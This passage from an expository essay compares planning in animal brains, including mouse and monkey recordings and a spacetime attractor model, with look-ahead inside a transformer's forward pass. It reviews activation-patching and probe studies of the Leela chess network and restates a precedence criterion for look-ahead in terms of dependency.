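A loop also makes memory hard to tell from planning, because the last lap and the next one usually contain the same places. So El-Gaby and colleagues examined the variation between laps. When a neuron fired more than usual at its point in the loop, the mouse was more likely to visit the associated place later, sometimes tens of seconds later. This held after accounting for the mouse's choices over the previous ten laps, and it held for unrewarded places along the way too. Activity at the other times tested did not predict more visits. The result supports the choice criterion, but the analysis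 linked each neuron to one place at a time, so the claim that the whole route is represented at once is inferred from many neurons. Nobody altered the activity to see whether the route changed.

### A network that settles on a path

*A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* (Jensen, Doohan et al., 2026) proposes a network, called a spacetime attractor, that could explain how a brain arrives at such a pattern without having been shown the sequence. An attractor network's activity settles into one of a limited set of stable patterns. In the brain's compass system, for instance, neurons for similar headings excite each other and inhibit the rest, so the network settles on one heading. In the spacetime attractor, each stable pattern represents an entire path.

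Each neuron in the network stands for a location and a delay. A neuron for location C with a delay of 2 is active when the animal expects to be at C after two actions. Neurons with neighbouring delays excite each other if the animal can move between their locations in one action, so the connections match the map of the environment. Neurons with the same delay but different locations inhibit each other, because the animal cannot be in two places at once. Neurons with a delay of 0 receive the animal's current location as input, and neurons at each later delay receive the reward expected at each location at that time.

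Leaving out noise, the activity r of the neuron for location i at delay δ is stable when

r(δ, i) ∝ e^(βR(δ, i)) × Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ r(δ−1, j) × Σₖ Aₖᵢ r(δ+1, k).

R is the reward expected at that place and time, and β sets its weight. A is the map, with an entry of 1 where a move is possible and 0 where it is not. The first sum measures how well the location follows from the previous step, and the second measures how well it leads to the next step. The activities at each delay add up to 1.

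Take a grid with A, B and C in the top row and D, E and F beneath them. The animal starts at A, and a large reward will be at F after three actions. The animal must move on every action, so it can go through B and C, B and E, or D and E. A smaller reward will be at C after two actions, large enough to multiply the activity of C at that delay by 20. Suppose the network has already settled on A for the present and F for the third action, and that the remaining options start out equal. Applying the formula to both middle steps at once gives these activities:

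| Update | After one action: B | After one action: D | After two actions: C | After two actions: E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Settled | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

B carries no reward, but its activity rises because it leads to C. The network represents all the steps vaguely from the start and sharpens them together, rather than running through A, B, C and F in turn. The animal then moves to the most active location one action ahead, and the remaining plan shifts so that C is now one action away and F is two. El-Gaby and colleagues observed a similar shift in mice.

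The network takes time to settle on a plan. In the simulations by Jensen and colleagues, it ran for 400 updates before each move, eight times the time constant that governs how fast its neurons change. When two routes were equally good, both were partly active at first, before the network settled on one. A recording made too early would therefore show several possible futures rather than a single plan.

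### Comparison with simpler learners

Jensen and colleagues compared their network with two standard models: temporal-difference learning, which is model-free, and the successor representation. The successor representation stores how much time the animal can expect to spend in each location, given where it starts. Multiplying those times by the current rewards gives the value of each location, so this model can adapt to a new goal without relearning the map.

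Temporal-difference learning, the successor representation and the spacetime attractor could all reach a goal that never moved. When the goal changed between trials, only temporal-difference learning failed. Only the spacetime attractor succeeded when the goal moved during a trial or when every location had a new random reward at every moment. The successor representation fails in these tasks because it records how long the animal will spend in a place but not when, so it cannot represent that location C is worth visiting on the second action but not on the third.

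One of the journal's reviewers pointed out that this advantage comes largely from giving each future time its own neurons. The preprint acknowledged that temporal-difference learning and the successor representation could also use states that combine place and time. The comparison therefore supports representing future times separately, but provides less evidence about whether settling is the best way to choose among them.

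### What trained networks learned

The hand-built network plans this way because its designers wired it to. To test whether training would produce the same solution, Jensen and colleagues trained recurrent networks on the task with random rewards at every place and time. They trained the networks only to choose the correct next action, with penalties for high activity and large weights. The networks received the rewards during an initial planning period, then had to act without seeing them again.

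Linear probes could read the network's future locations from its activity at the end of planning. The researchers tested each probe only on current locations left out of its training, so it could not succeed by learning which future locations usually follow which current ones. A probe trained at one time to read the location two actions ahead also worked at other times. The connections between the activity patterns for successive steps had a correlation of 0.91 with the map of the environment, compared with 0.72 for the maps of other environments. The second correlation is high because the mazes resembled each other, so the difference between the two correlations is the informative part.

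The researchers then gave a trained network two routes of similar value, let it settle on the better one, and stimulated one location on the other route. Weak stimulation had little effect, but strong stimulation switched the network's representation to the whole of the other route, including steps that the researchers had not stimulated. This matches the causal criterion more closely than any of the disruptions of hippocampal ripples, because the researchers chose which content to add and could predict what else should change. When the stimulation stopped, the trained network returned to its original plan, whereas the hand-built network kept the new one.

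Networks trained on fixed or moving goals did not reliably develop explicit representations of future locations, and they failed at the harder task. A network can therefore solve some navigation problems without this kind of plan. In another experiment, where the walls changed on every trial, trained networks represented future *moves* between locations. Information about a wall suppressed the moves it blocked, so the plan could adapt when routes opened or closed without any change to the weights, as the flexibility criterion requires.

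### Objections to the theory

eLife published two reviews alongside the unrevised preprint of *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, with no author response. Both reviewers questioned whether the network is really an attractor. The term usually describes patterns that a network's own connections sustain for a long time, and the simulations were short relative to the time constants of the neurons. The published article partly answers this. When the researchers switched off the reward input to the hand-built network, its plan dissolved into diffuse activity around the current location, so that version does need continuous input. The trained networks kept their plans without it. For the order criterion, it matters more that the steps are present together than whether they would persist unaided.

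The reviewers also asked where the reward inputs come from. Inputs that specify future rewards by place and time might already contain most of the plan, leaving the network only to read it out. Jensen and colleagues assume that the rewards are known, which is a serious gap in the theory as an account of the brain but less damaging to the claim that the network plans. In the grid example, no input favours B, so the network has to find it by combining the rewards with the map. In the random-reward task, every location has a value at every moment, and the input does not mark which sequences of locations form a possible path.

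One reviewer asked about scale. The main tasks lasted six actions on a 4 × 4 grid, and the number of neurons grows with each additional step. The same reviewer suggested that networks trained on trials of fixed length might develop activity related to future times whatever method they used. Fixed trial length less easily explains why the connections match the map and why stimulation switches a whole route.

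The spacetime attractor is not yet confirmed as the mechanism of prefrontal planning. The monkey and mouse recordings inspired it, so they cannot be independent tests of it. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* simulates the same monkey task with another planning model, so nearly separate subspaces are not enough to tell which theory is right. Jensen and colleagues propose a more decisive experiment, which would stimulate the neurons for a location at a given delay and test whether the animal becomes more likely to go there after that number of actions.

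### Step-by-step simulation in people

Human brain imaging provides evidence for the alternative, that the brain goes through future states one at a time. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (Chen, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) describes a magnetoencephalography experiment in which people learned nine objects arranged in a one-way loop. Each object had a colour and a category, such as animal or vehicle. Participants then had to decide whether to accept offers, each of which specified a starting object, a feature that earned points and a feature that ended the run. Each object with the rewarded feature earned two points and every other object lost one, so if animals were rewarded, a run with two animals and one fruit was worth three points. In the later test phases, 72 of the 81 offers were new, so participants could not rely on remembered answers.

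The experimenters selected the participants whose choices best fitted a strategy based on the learned loop and compared their brain activity on trials that began with neighbouring objects. Suppose that a dog follows a taxi in the loop. If people go through the objects in order, a trial that starts at the taxi should reach the dog, and each object after it, one step later than a trial that starts at the dog. The experimenters found this constant delay and traced it to the hippocampus on the first day. A week later, they found it in the prefrontal cortex as well.

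A code that held all the steps at once would not obviously produce such a shift. In a spacetime attractor, "the dog now" and "the dog after one action" are different patterns, and neither turns into the other while the person sits still and thinks. Jensen and colleagues also suggest that the prefrontal cortex settles on plans in familiar environments, while slower search handles new ones. The prefrontal finding complicates that suggestion, because these participants had known the loop for a week.

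The task may have encouraged this strategy. The value of an offer was a running total along a loop with no branches or choice of route, and participants had to notice when to stop, so counting through the objects was the natural method. Chen and colleagues found the same shift in a recurrent network trained on the task, but they had built the network to request information about one object at a time. Its agreement with the human data shows that serial simulation can produce the pattern, but not whether a network free to use another method would also have produced it.

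Serial and simultaneous codes can also work together. Chen and colleagues reanalysed recordings from monkeys that looked at two options in turn before choosing. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, represented the value of the first option when the monkey looked at it. As the activity came to represent the second option's value too, the representation of the first rotated into a different direction, and both values could be read from the activity at the same time.

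### Consequences for the criteria

Serial order in time is therefore good evidence that a brain represents a path, but it is not required. The order criterion was meant to rule out a brain that represents only the destination. A simultaneous code can also rule this out if an observer can read the intermediate steps separately and tell what order they come in, as with the ranks in monkeys and the lags in mice. The strongest biological evidence for such codes comes from remembered sequences and practised loops, so it remains open whether animals also work out new routes this way.

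Even when a plan's steps are all represented at once, the plan still has to form before it can guide an action. In the spacetime attractor, it forms over many updates, so an experimenter can compare the activity early and late in that process and check whether the later steps of the path have begun to influence the first one by the time the animal moves.

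## What "before" can refer to in a transformer

A transformer's forward pass has no repeated updates like those of the spacetime attractor, so "before" has to refer to some other ordering. The candidates are the depth of the layers, the position of tokens in the text, the order in which the model generates tokens, and clock time on the hardware. Which of two activations came first can depend on the ordering used.

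### Layer depth

Layer depth orders the stages of the computation, since each layer takes input only from earlier ones. According to *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading* (2026), Voita and colleagues found in 2019 that in language models, information about the current token fades from layer to layer while information about the next one accumulates.

If depth stands in for time, the precedence criterion requires a later step to be represented in a layer before the one where the model makes the choice. The shift that Voita and colleagues found limits what counts as evidence, because a late layer that represents the next token is representing the choice itself as it forms. Evidence for look-ahead therefore has to concern something beyond the next token.

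### Token position

Token position orders the text. In the usual kind of language model, each token can attend only to itself and the tokens to its left, but the model doesn't process a prompt one token after another, the way a rat takes steps along a track. *Accelerating Language Model Workflows with Prompt Choreography* (2025) describes two phases, in which the model first encodes all the input tokens in parallel and then produces its output one token at a time. In Leela, the positions are squares that can all attend to one another, so they have no order.

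On this reading, the precedence criterion would require the representation to be to the left of the choice. A language model chooses its next token at the last position, so this requirement excludes almost nothing in the prompt. Being further left also doesn't guarantee that a representation influences the choice, as a small example shows.

In a transformer with three layers and four positions, where each position attends only to itself and the positions to its left, layer 2 uses the results of layer 1 at positions 1 to 4 to compute its result at position 4. The state at layer 1, position 2 can therefore affect that result, but the state at layer 3, position 2 can't, even though position 2 comes earlier in the text, because nothing passes from layer 3 down to layer 2. In general, one state can affect another within the pass only if it is in a lower layer and no further to the right.

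| State | Can it affect layer 2, position 4? | Can it affect the token chosen at position 4? |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, position 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Layer 2, position 2 | No: same layer | Yes, through layer 3 |
| Layer 3, position 2 | No: higher layer | No |
| Layer 1, position 4 | Yes | Yes |

Information from a higher layer can reach lower layers at a later position only through a generated token. For example, if the model generated the token at position 3, that token carries some information from layer 3 at position 2 into the lower layers at position 3.

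Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, treat the restriction as a defect because it keeps the model from using high-level representations that it has already computed. Their Feedback Transformer merges the results of all layers at each position into one memory, which every layer at later positions can read. The state at layer 3, position 2 can then affect the state at layer 2, position 4. The drawback is that the network has to finish each position before starting the next. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) reports the same drawback for another design that feeds results forward from token to token throughout the prompt. Such networks compute token positions in order, whereas in an ordinary transformer position mainly limits which states can affect which.

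### Successive generated tokens

A model generates its tokens one after another in time, because each pass needs the token from the previous pass as input. This is the closest parallel to an animal's behaviour, in which each action leads to a new situation.

The precedence criterion then requires the model to represent a later word during a pass that produces an earlier one. A model could fail this test when writing "la lune" in French, where the feminine article "la" comes before the noun. It might choose "la" because that article is common in similar sentences, and choose "lune" only in the next pass. The model is looking ahead only if information about the noun is already present in the pass that produces the article and influences the choice of article.

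This again concerns a single pass, because the representation of "lune" has to come before the choice of "la" within that pass. The same is true of Leela. Anything it represents about its move after next comes before that move, since the opponent has yet to reply. It is harder to show that the representation comes before the choice of the *present* move.

### Clock time on the hardware

A computer calculates each activation at a particular moment, and an engineer could log those moments as a physiologist logs spikes. However, the moments depend on the software that schedules the work. For example, a common technique called chunked prefill splits a long prompt into pieces and processes them in turn. *SARATHI* (2023) gives the example of splitting a prompt of about a thousand tokens into four chunks of 256, with an attention mask that still lets each token attend to everything before it and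 nothing after it. *QUOKA* (2026) derives the technique from leftward attention, since no token's computation depends on the results of tokens to its right.

In the small example, a run without chunks goes layer by layer, so the computer calculates layer 2, position 4 before layer 3, position 2. If the software splits the prompt into two chunks of two tokens, the computer finishes all three layers for positions 1 and 2 before it starts on position 3, so it calculates layer 3, position 2 before layer 2, position 4. The network does the same calculation under both schedules, and neither state can affect the other.

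Schedules vary in practice. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (2026) tested two programs for running language models, with a context of 16,384 tokens on a 24-gigabyte graphics processor, and found that SGLang split prompts into chunks while vLLM did not. *TeraPipe* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2021) uses a different schedule for training, in which the hardware computes one layer for the current token while computing the next layer for the previous token. The resulting model has exactly the same accuracy. A criterion that defines "before" by clock time could therefore give different results for the same network depending on the software that runs it.

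### "Before" as dependency

Computer scientists met a similar problem in distributed systems, where computers exchange messages with a noticeable delay. Lamport's *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978) defined "happened before" without relying on a clock. According to *COSC441 Concurrent Programming*, a set of University of Otago lecture notes, an event happens before another if it comes earlier in the same thread of work, or if it is the sending of a message and the other is its receipt. If a happened before b, and b before c, then a happened before c. When no chain of such steps connects two events, neither happened before the other, so the relation is a partial order, meaning it can leave some pairs of events unranked.

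The definition suits a transformer well if each activation counts as an event, and attention and the residual stream carry messages between events. The activation at layer 1, position 2 happened before the one at layer 2, position 4. Between the activations at layer 3, position 2 and layer 2, position 4, neither happened before the other, so the hardware can compute them in either order.

### The precedence criterion restated

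The precedence criterion excludes much of the replay seen in rats, which follows a movement or a reward. It excludes nothing inside a single forward pass, because all twelve states in the small example are computed before the model outputs a token. Three of them, at layer 3 in positions 1 to 3, cannot affect that output, yet they would still meet the criterion in its original form.

A version based on dependency works better. It requires the representation of a later step to be upstream of the present choice and to feed into it. A state is upstream if a chain of dependencies leads from it to the choice, which anyone can check from the network's design. In the example, nine of the twelve states are upstream. A state feeds into the choice if the network actually uses it to make that choice, and testing this usually takes an intervention such as activation patching.

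The second half of the restated criterion matters most in Leela because any square can attend to any other, so nearly every state is upstream and the design alone excludes very little. The restated criterion is still weaker than the causal criterion, because it requires the represented step only to influence the choice, not to change it in the way the step's content predicts.

### When a representation comes too late

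A choice can also be settled some way before the output, just as a rat in a start box may have chosen its destination before its place cells represent the route. In *Racing Thoughts*, Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) found evidence of this in language models. They gave the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model short texts such as "I am holding a fishing rod. I see a bank," then asked whether the bank was a geographical feature or a financial institution. Unrelated sentences around the clue made the task harder. Other questions were about capital cities the text had renamed and the gender of people in various professions.

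The activations at "bank" must first incorporate the clue about fishing, and attention must then carry the result to the question at the end. Both processes run through the layers in parallel. If attention carries information from "bank" in too early a layer, the activations at the question receive the wrong meaning, and improvements at "bank" in later layers cannot help.

Three findings support this account. The words of the question attended to "bank" and its counterparts most in the middle layers. The model's eventual answer became readable at the last position around layer 20 of 42. Cutting attention to the clue in blocks of five layers reduced accuracy only when the block was in roughly the first half of the network.

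They then copied the activation at "bank" from a later layer back into an earlier one, and the model answered more questions correctly. The copied activation passed through some layers twice, so the extra processing might have caused the improvement. To rule this out, they held the activation fixed from the earlier layer up to the layer it had come from, and the improvement remained. They searched many combinations of layers for each pair of questions and counted a pair as correct if any combination worked, which inflates the gain. Random noise helped far less when tested with its own search.

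The experiment shows that a state can exist before the output and still come too late to affect it. Similarly, a chess network's representation of a future move would fail the restated criterion if it appeared only in layers after the network's choice had settled. The experiment is not evidence of look-ahead, because it concerns the meaning of words already in the text.

### Layers and human processing time

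If layers form an ordered process, that process might resemble the course of human thought. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, tested this with 18 language models and two vision models in six domains, five of which had human data. The tasks included naming capital cities, classifying animals, judging logical arguments and recognising objects in distorted pictures. Some questions had a tempting wrong answer, such as Chicago for the capital of Illinois or fish for the category of a whale.

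The researchers used the *logit lens*, which applies a model's final readout to the activations of an intermediate layer, to follow the model's preferences through its layers. They measured how strongly the model had favoured the tempting answer before its final preference, and the layer from which it consistently favoured the correct answer. Both measures were generally higher for questions with a tempting wrong answer, although the first was not higher for the logic and gender questions. One mid-sized model tended to favour the tempting city in its middle layers and the true capital in later ones.

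The researchers then tried to predict people's accuracy, response times and other signs of effort, such as how often they pressed backspace. They started with statistical models based only on measurements from the network's final layer, then added one measure of change across the layers at a time. This often improved the predictions, including when the starting measurements came from a middle layer. But many combinations of network and measure explained almost none of the variation between questions, and larger networks did not always predict better.

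These results support treating the layers as stages of a process, because the intermediate layers contain information, missing from the output, about what people find difficult. But they do not support matching individual layers to moments in human thought. Hu and colleagues compare summaries of the whole process and say that they do not aim to link particular "time slices". Some of these summaries barely depend on the order of the layers. A total over all layers, for instance, is the same whatever order the values are added in. A preference that settles in a late layer also doesn't mean that the model deliberated longer, since it runs every layer for every question. None of the tasks required a model to represent its own future actions.

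*Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) compares layers with time more directly, using a "temporal score" that measures how closely the order of a model's layers follows the order of brain responses after a word appears. The score rose with model size and with the amount of preceding text, and models with higher scores also tended to predict brain activity better (correlation 0.54). Depth may therefore correspond roughly to time in human language processing. The restated precedence criterion does not require this correspondence, because late layers depend on early ones whether or not they match stages in the brain.

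### Does look-ahead need duration?

One could object that dependency is a poor substitute for time, because an agent looks ahead over time. It represents a step, works out where the step leads, and then reconsiders the step in light of the result. A forward pass can't be prolonged the way a rat's pause can, and in that respect it resembles a reflex with many connections between stimulus and response.

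Fan and colleagues point out that no part of a standard transformer receives its own output within a pass, and that the number of layers limits how often the network can update what it represents. They tested the consequences by having networks output the final position of a simulated agent after 100 random moves and turns on a small grid. A person could do this by writing down the current position and revising it after each move, but a standard transformer has to pass the information up a layer for each revision. The standard transformer reached 68 per cent accuracy and the Feedback Transformer reached 100 per cent.

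*The Place of Time in Cognition* examines Tim van Gelder and Robert Port's claim that cognitive processes "always unfold in real time". On one reading, they mean that the timing of events always matters to how a cognitive system operates. If that is true, a description that gives only the order in which steps depend on one another leaves out part of what thinking is.

In the animal experiments, timing allowed researchers to rule out one direction of cause and effect, because activity that follows a movement cannot have caused it. They needed timing because they could not trace every connection in the rat's brain. In a transformer, the connections are known, and we can tell directly from them which states could have influenced the choice. The argument did not depend on how long a sweep lasted, so Johnson and Redish's sweeps would have supported the same conclusion if they had been ten times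 faster.

*The Place of Time in Cognition* reports a similar view from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who held that duration is a property of the physical medium, not of the kind of mental process it carries out. Even if everyone took the same time to divide 256 by 16, that time would not be part of what division is. Response times still help researchers decide which of two procedures a person is using.

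Insisting on real time would also exclude too much. If Leela's search program ran on a computer half as fast but examined the same number of positions, it would consider the same lines and choose the same move. Its timing doesn't affect how it operates, yet a program that tries out moves one after another is about as clear a case of look-ahead as there is.

The demand for *revision* is harder to answer because it concerns what the process does rather than how long it takes. In the grid example from the spacetime attractor, one update raised the activity for location C, and the next used that result to raise the activity for B, the location on the way to C. If a network performed each update in a separate layer, one pass through three layers would contain the same representations, each depending on the same earlier ones, and would lead to the same move. Anyone who says that only the original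 network looks ahead would have to hold that reusing the same neurons matters in itself.

A stored table of best moves would still fail the restated criterion, because it contains no representation of C that could influence the choice of B. The criterion can therefore distinguish look-ahead from a reflex without referring to duration.

The objection is right that a single pass cannot spend more computation on a hard position, so the thinking-time criterion cannot be applied there. Fixed depth also limits how many dependent revisions fit into one pass. But the task on which the standard transformer did badly involved a hundred moves in a row, and a chess network that considers its next move, the reply and the move after that may need only a few such revisions.

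## Testing for look-ahead in a chess network's single pass

Chess suits these criteria because each puzzle has an agreed best line, and researchers can look for that line's moves in the activations of particular squares. Jenner and colleagues published the first such test on Leela in 2024, and later studies have extended it and found some of its limits. These studies count each side's turn as one move, so the first move is the one Leela chooses, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is Leela's next move. In the earlier example, a knight moves to g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook gives checkmate on h4.

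### Choosing puzzles and altering boards

Strong players handle many positions without calculating, so Jenner and colleagues looked for positions where simple rules were likely to fail. They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a listed best line for both sides. They discarded any puzzle where a much smaller network, with 390,000 parameters to Leela's 109 million, gave more than 10 per cent probability to any of the player's moves in the line. Of the rest, they kept those where Leela gave each of the player's moves at least 50 per cent and the small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50 per cent. The last condition favoured lines where the reply was obvious. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

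Because the filters keep only puzzles that Leela solves, the results can't show what happens when it looks ahead and still chooses the wrong move. The remaining set also contains many sacrifices. In 83 per cent of its puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the original puzzles, the opponent replies by moving to the square the player has just moved to, usually to capture the piece there.

Activation patching also requires an altered version of each board. The researchers generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept changes that cut Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10 per cent but barely lowered the small network's preference for it. From these, they picked the one that changed the small network's preferences least. The two boards therefore differ in a detail that ruins the winning line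 but has little effect on a weaker network's output.

### Which squares matter, and in which layers

The researchers patched one square in one layer at a time and measured how much this lowered the log odds of the winning move. The log odds of a move with probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)).

In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average. A move with a probability of 50 per cent has log odds of 0, so a loss of 1.88 leaves it with

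p = 1 / (1 + e^1.88) ≈ 0.13,

or 13 per cent. The same loss would take a move from 90 per cent to 58 per cent. For comparison, the researchers set aside the first and third moves' target squares and the altered square, and took whichever of the other 61 squares had the largest effect in each puzzle. The average loss was only 0.55, enough to take a move from 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

The important square changes with depth. In the early layers, it is the altered square, the only place the two inputs differ. In the middle layers, it is the third move's target square, h4 in the example. In the last layers, it is the first move's target square, g6, which Leela uses to score the knight move.

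This result meets the restated precedence criterion, because the activation at h4 comes before the choice in the computation and the choice depends on it. The result does not settle whether the content criterion is met, because the altered boards may often ruin the winning line by changing a fact about h4 in the current position, such as whether an enemy piece guards it.

### How information leaves the third move's square

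Jenner and colleagues next patched the output of each attention head and found that head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) mattered far more than the rest. In 29.8 per cent of puzzles, the head's largest attention weight carried information from the third move's target square to the first move's. Setting this weight to zero lowered the winning move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Across all the puzzles, this did far more damage than setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together.

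However, this route seems specialised. In puzzles where the first and second moves land on different squares, removing the other 4,095 weights did more damage than removing the one, so the evidence for this head comes mainly from sacrifices.

A further experiment tests more directly what Leela represents. The researchers identified 78 of 360 attention heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. If Leela represents a rook arriving on h4, it might use the rook heads to compute what a rook there would attack. The researchers therefore took the heads matching the piece that would make the third move and blocked them from carrying information out of that move's target square. They left intact the connection to the square where the piece currently stands, so Leela could still represent the move itself.

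In 60 per cent of puzzles, the winning move's log odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other kinds of piece, or blocking a random square, had little effect. This contrast is the study's best evidence that the square carries information about a future move, because a general weakness of the square would not obviously matter only through the heads for one kind of piece, particularly a piece that has yet to arrive. The experiment used only puzzles whose best line continued past the third move, so that the third move still had consequences to work out.

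### Reading the third move

The researchers also trained a probe to name the third move's target square. They gave it the first move's target, which can be read from Leela's output, and had it score each square y by

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h₁) + c,

where h_y is the activation at y, h₁ is the activation at the first move's target, and U, V and c are learned. This has the same form as the query-key comparison in an attention head. The probe names the square with the highest score.

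A probe applied after layer 12 correctly identified the third move in 92 per cent of the test puzzles. The same kind of probe reached only 15 per cent on a copy of Leela with random weights, so most of its success depends on what Leela learned. The 92 per cent figure applies only to puzzles that Leela solves and that have a single clear line, because other positions may have no particular third move to find.

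The probe was most accurate in layers where patching the third move's square had already begun to have less effect. By then, attention had moved much of the useful information to the first move's square. Probe accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to precedence, because a future move can be easiest to read after the network has finished using most of the information about it.

### Later moves and the opponent's replies

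*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves, using the same version of Leela. The results depended heavily on which squares the moves shared.

| Move | Can a probe read its target square? | Does patching that square hurt the winning first move? |
|---|---|---|
| Second (opponent) | Yes, with high accuracy | No clear direct effect |
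| Third (player) | Yes | Yes, most strongly after a sacrifice |
| Fourth (opponent) | Yes, but less well than the fifth | No clear direct effect |
| Fifth (player) | Yes, but less well than the third | From strong to almost none, depending on the puzzle |
| Seventh (player) | Only slightly better than in a random network | Small |

The fifth move's square had a strong effect when the opponent had just captured the player's piece and the player then moved elsewhere, but almost none when the player recaptured on the square the opponent had just reached. The same pattern held for the third move and partly for the seventh. Cruz takes this as a sign that Leela applies similar mechanisms at different points in a line instead of learning a separate rule for each. Some puzzle types were exceptions, and Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

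The seventh move seems to be near the limit of what these methods can detect, but Leela-type networks can solve longer puzzles. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, tested a newer and larger Leela network, BT4, on forced checkmates. Its accuracy fell from 99.9 per cent for mate in one to 58 per cent for mate in five, where the final move is the ninth. Solving a mate in five does not show that a single pass looks ahead to the ninth move, because the network runs again after every reply and can find a good first move without representing the mate.

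The missing effect for the opponent's moves is harder to interpret. A player who ignores the opponent's replies looks ahead poorly, yet the probes show that Leela's activations contain information about those replies. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies may be too obvious to need much computation, since the small network could usually find them. They also note that suppressing the opponent's best reply needn't make the first move look worse. For example, a knight sacrifice looks no worse if the network no longer represents the pawn capture that would follow. A test that measures only damage to the winning move could therefore miss a representation that Leela uses. Until an experiment changes the represented reply and shifts the first move as predicted, the evidence that Leela uses its representations of future moves covers only the player's own moves.

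### Comparing alternative lines

Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play per puzzle. To test whether Leela also represents an alternative line, Cruz searched about four million puzzles for positions where Leela assigned a probability of at least 30 per cent to each of two first moves and a high probability to one continuation of each. Only 609 positions met all the conditions.

In puzzles with two lines, A and B, patching the target square of B's third move often made A's first move more likely, and vice versa. This is partly because the moves' probabilities add up to one and Leela gives most of the total to two moves, so lowering one tends to raise the other. But the result still shows that the later square in each line supports that line's first move. The effects were smaller than in the single-line puzzles and varied between groups of puzzles, the largest of which had only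 111.

BT4 also seems to use largely separate internal features to support rival moves. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) approximated each layer's computation with a large set of components, called features, only a few of which are active at any square. Many features match recognisable chess facts, such as which squares a rook defends. For each of the two likeliest moves in a position, they identified the 100 features that most influenced it. On average, about 7 per cent of the features in the two sets combined appeared in both. Suppressing a feature affected later features supporting the same move much more than those supporting the other move.

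This fits Cruz's finding that L12H12 handled the two lines largely independently. Leela may work out candidate moves side by side and compare them only at the end, whereas a search program examines its lines one at a time. However, most of the features Lin and colleagues describe concern the present board, and a network can weigh two moves in parallel without looking ahead along either. Lin and colleagues report one puzzle in which the features recover the kind of look-ahead found by Jenner and colleagues.

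### Does depth follow the order of play?

We can apply the order criterion to a single pass by treating layer depth as a stand-in for time. If Leela works forward through a line, the third move should become readable in an earlier layer than the fifth, and the fifth in an earlier layer than the seventh. If it works backward from the end, this order should be reversed.

Neither pattern appears in the reported results. Cruz found that a probe's accuracy rose through the layers for both near and distant moves, and generally peaked at layer 13 in the puzzles used to compare the two sides' moves. The probe was less accurate for distant moves, but this is not a difference in timing.

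A fixed threshold could make moves that develop together look as if they develop in sequence. Suppose the probe beats its random-network baseline by 20, 40 and 80 percentage points for the third move at layers 4, 8 and 12, and by 10, 20 and 40 points for the fifth. If a move counts as present once the gain reaches 40 points, the third move appears at layer 8 and the fifth at layer 12. But both reach half their final gain at layer 8, so they have developed together. A fair test would compare each move with its own baseline and maximum. Neither Jenner and colleagues nor Cruz reports such a test, so the order in which moves first become readable remains open.

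In the patching results, the third move's square matters most in the middle layers and the first move's square matters most later, which reverses the order of play. This shift need not reflect the order in which the network considers the moves. Leela scores a move from its source and target squares, so whatever information the network uses must reach one of those squares by the final layer. A network that relied only on facts about the present board would show the same late shift towards them. Lin and colleagues found such a shift in BT4 across 1,000 random positions, with influence on the chosen move concentrating almost entirely on its two squares by the last layer. The informative part of Jenner's result is that the information comes from the square of a future move.

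The backward flow resembles reverse replay in rats in that information about a later step comes before information about an earlier one. The reversal could be useful in both cases, because the value of a first step depends on where it leads.

The comparison fails in three respects. Reverse replay passes through the places along a path, while L12H12 can carry information directly from the fifth or seventh move's square to the first move's square. Replay also represents the places one after another, whereas Leela's third move is still readable after the first move's square has become dominant. The shift is mainly in how much each square influences the output. Finally, reverse replay often retraces a route the rat has just run, while none of Leela's moves has been played.

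Some of Cruz's puzzles come closer to a chain of steps. When the opponent captures on the first move's square and then again on the third's, L12H12 carries information from the fifth move's square to both the third's and the first's. Both transfers happen in one layer, so the head can't pass information that has just reached the third square on to the first. L13H3, in the next layer, appears to carry information from the third square to the first in puzzles of this type. Together, the two heads could carry information about the fifth move to the first square by way of the third. Cruz tested them separately, so nobody has shown that L13H3 passes on the information that L12H12 brings to the third square.

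Other connections may run forward, since the rook, bishop and knight heads appear to carry the consequences of the third move to other squares. These heads are spread fairly evenly through the network. Leela's single pass therefore has no one direction that matches forward or reverse replay. It comes closer to the simultaneous code in the prefrontal recordings, because several moves are readable at once and separate probes can distinguish them. The evidence for that kind of order is good for the third move, weaker for the fifth and very weak for the seventh.

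### Solutions that lose in the final layers

Jenner's puzzles could not test the choice criterion, because the researchers kept only positions where Leela played the first move of the line they were looking for. Positions where Leela does not play that move are more revealing. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025, revised 2026) used a version of the logit lens to find which move each layer of the same network would choose. They found 8,648 difficult puzzles, which they call *forgotten* puzzles, where an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first but the final output did not.

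Some of these early successes may be luck. A puzzle counts as forgotten if any one of many layers picks the right move. In the researchers' worked example, the early layers favoured captures. The correct move is a capture in 78 per cent of forgotten puzzles, so a layer with that preference could choose it without looking ahead.

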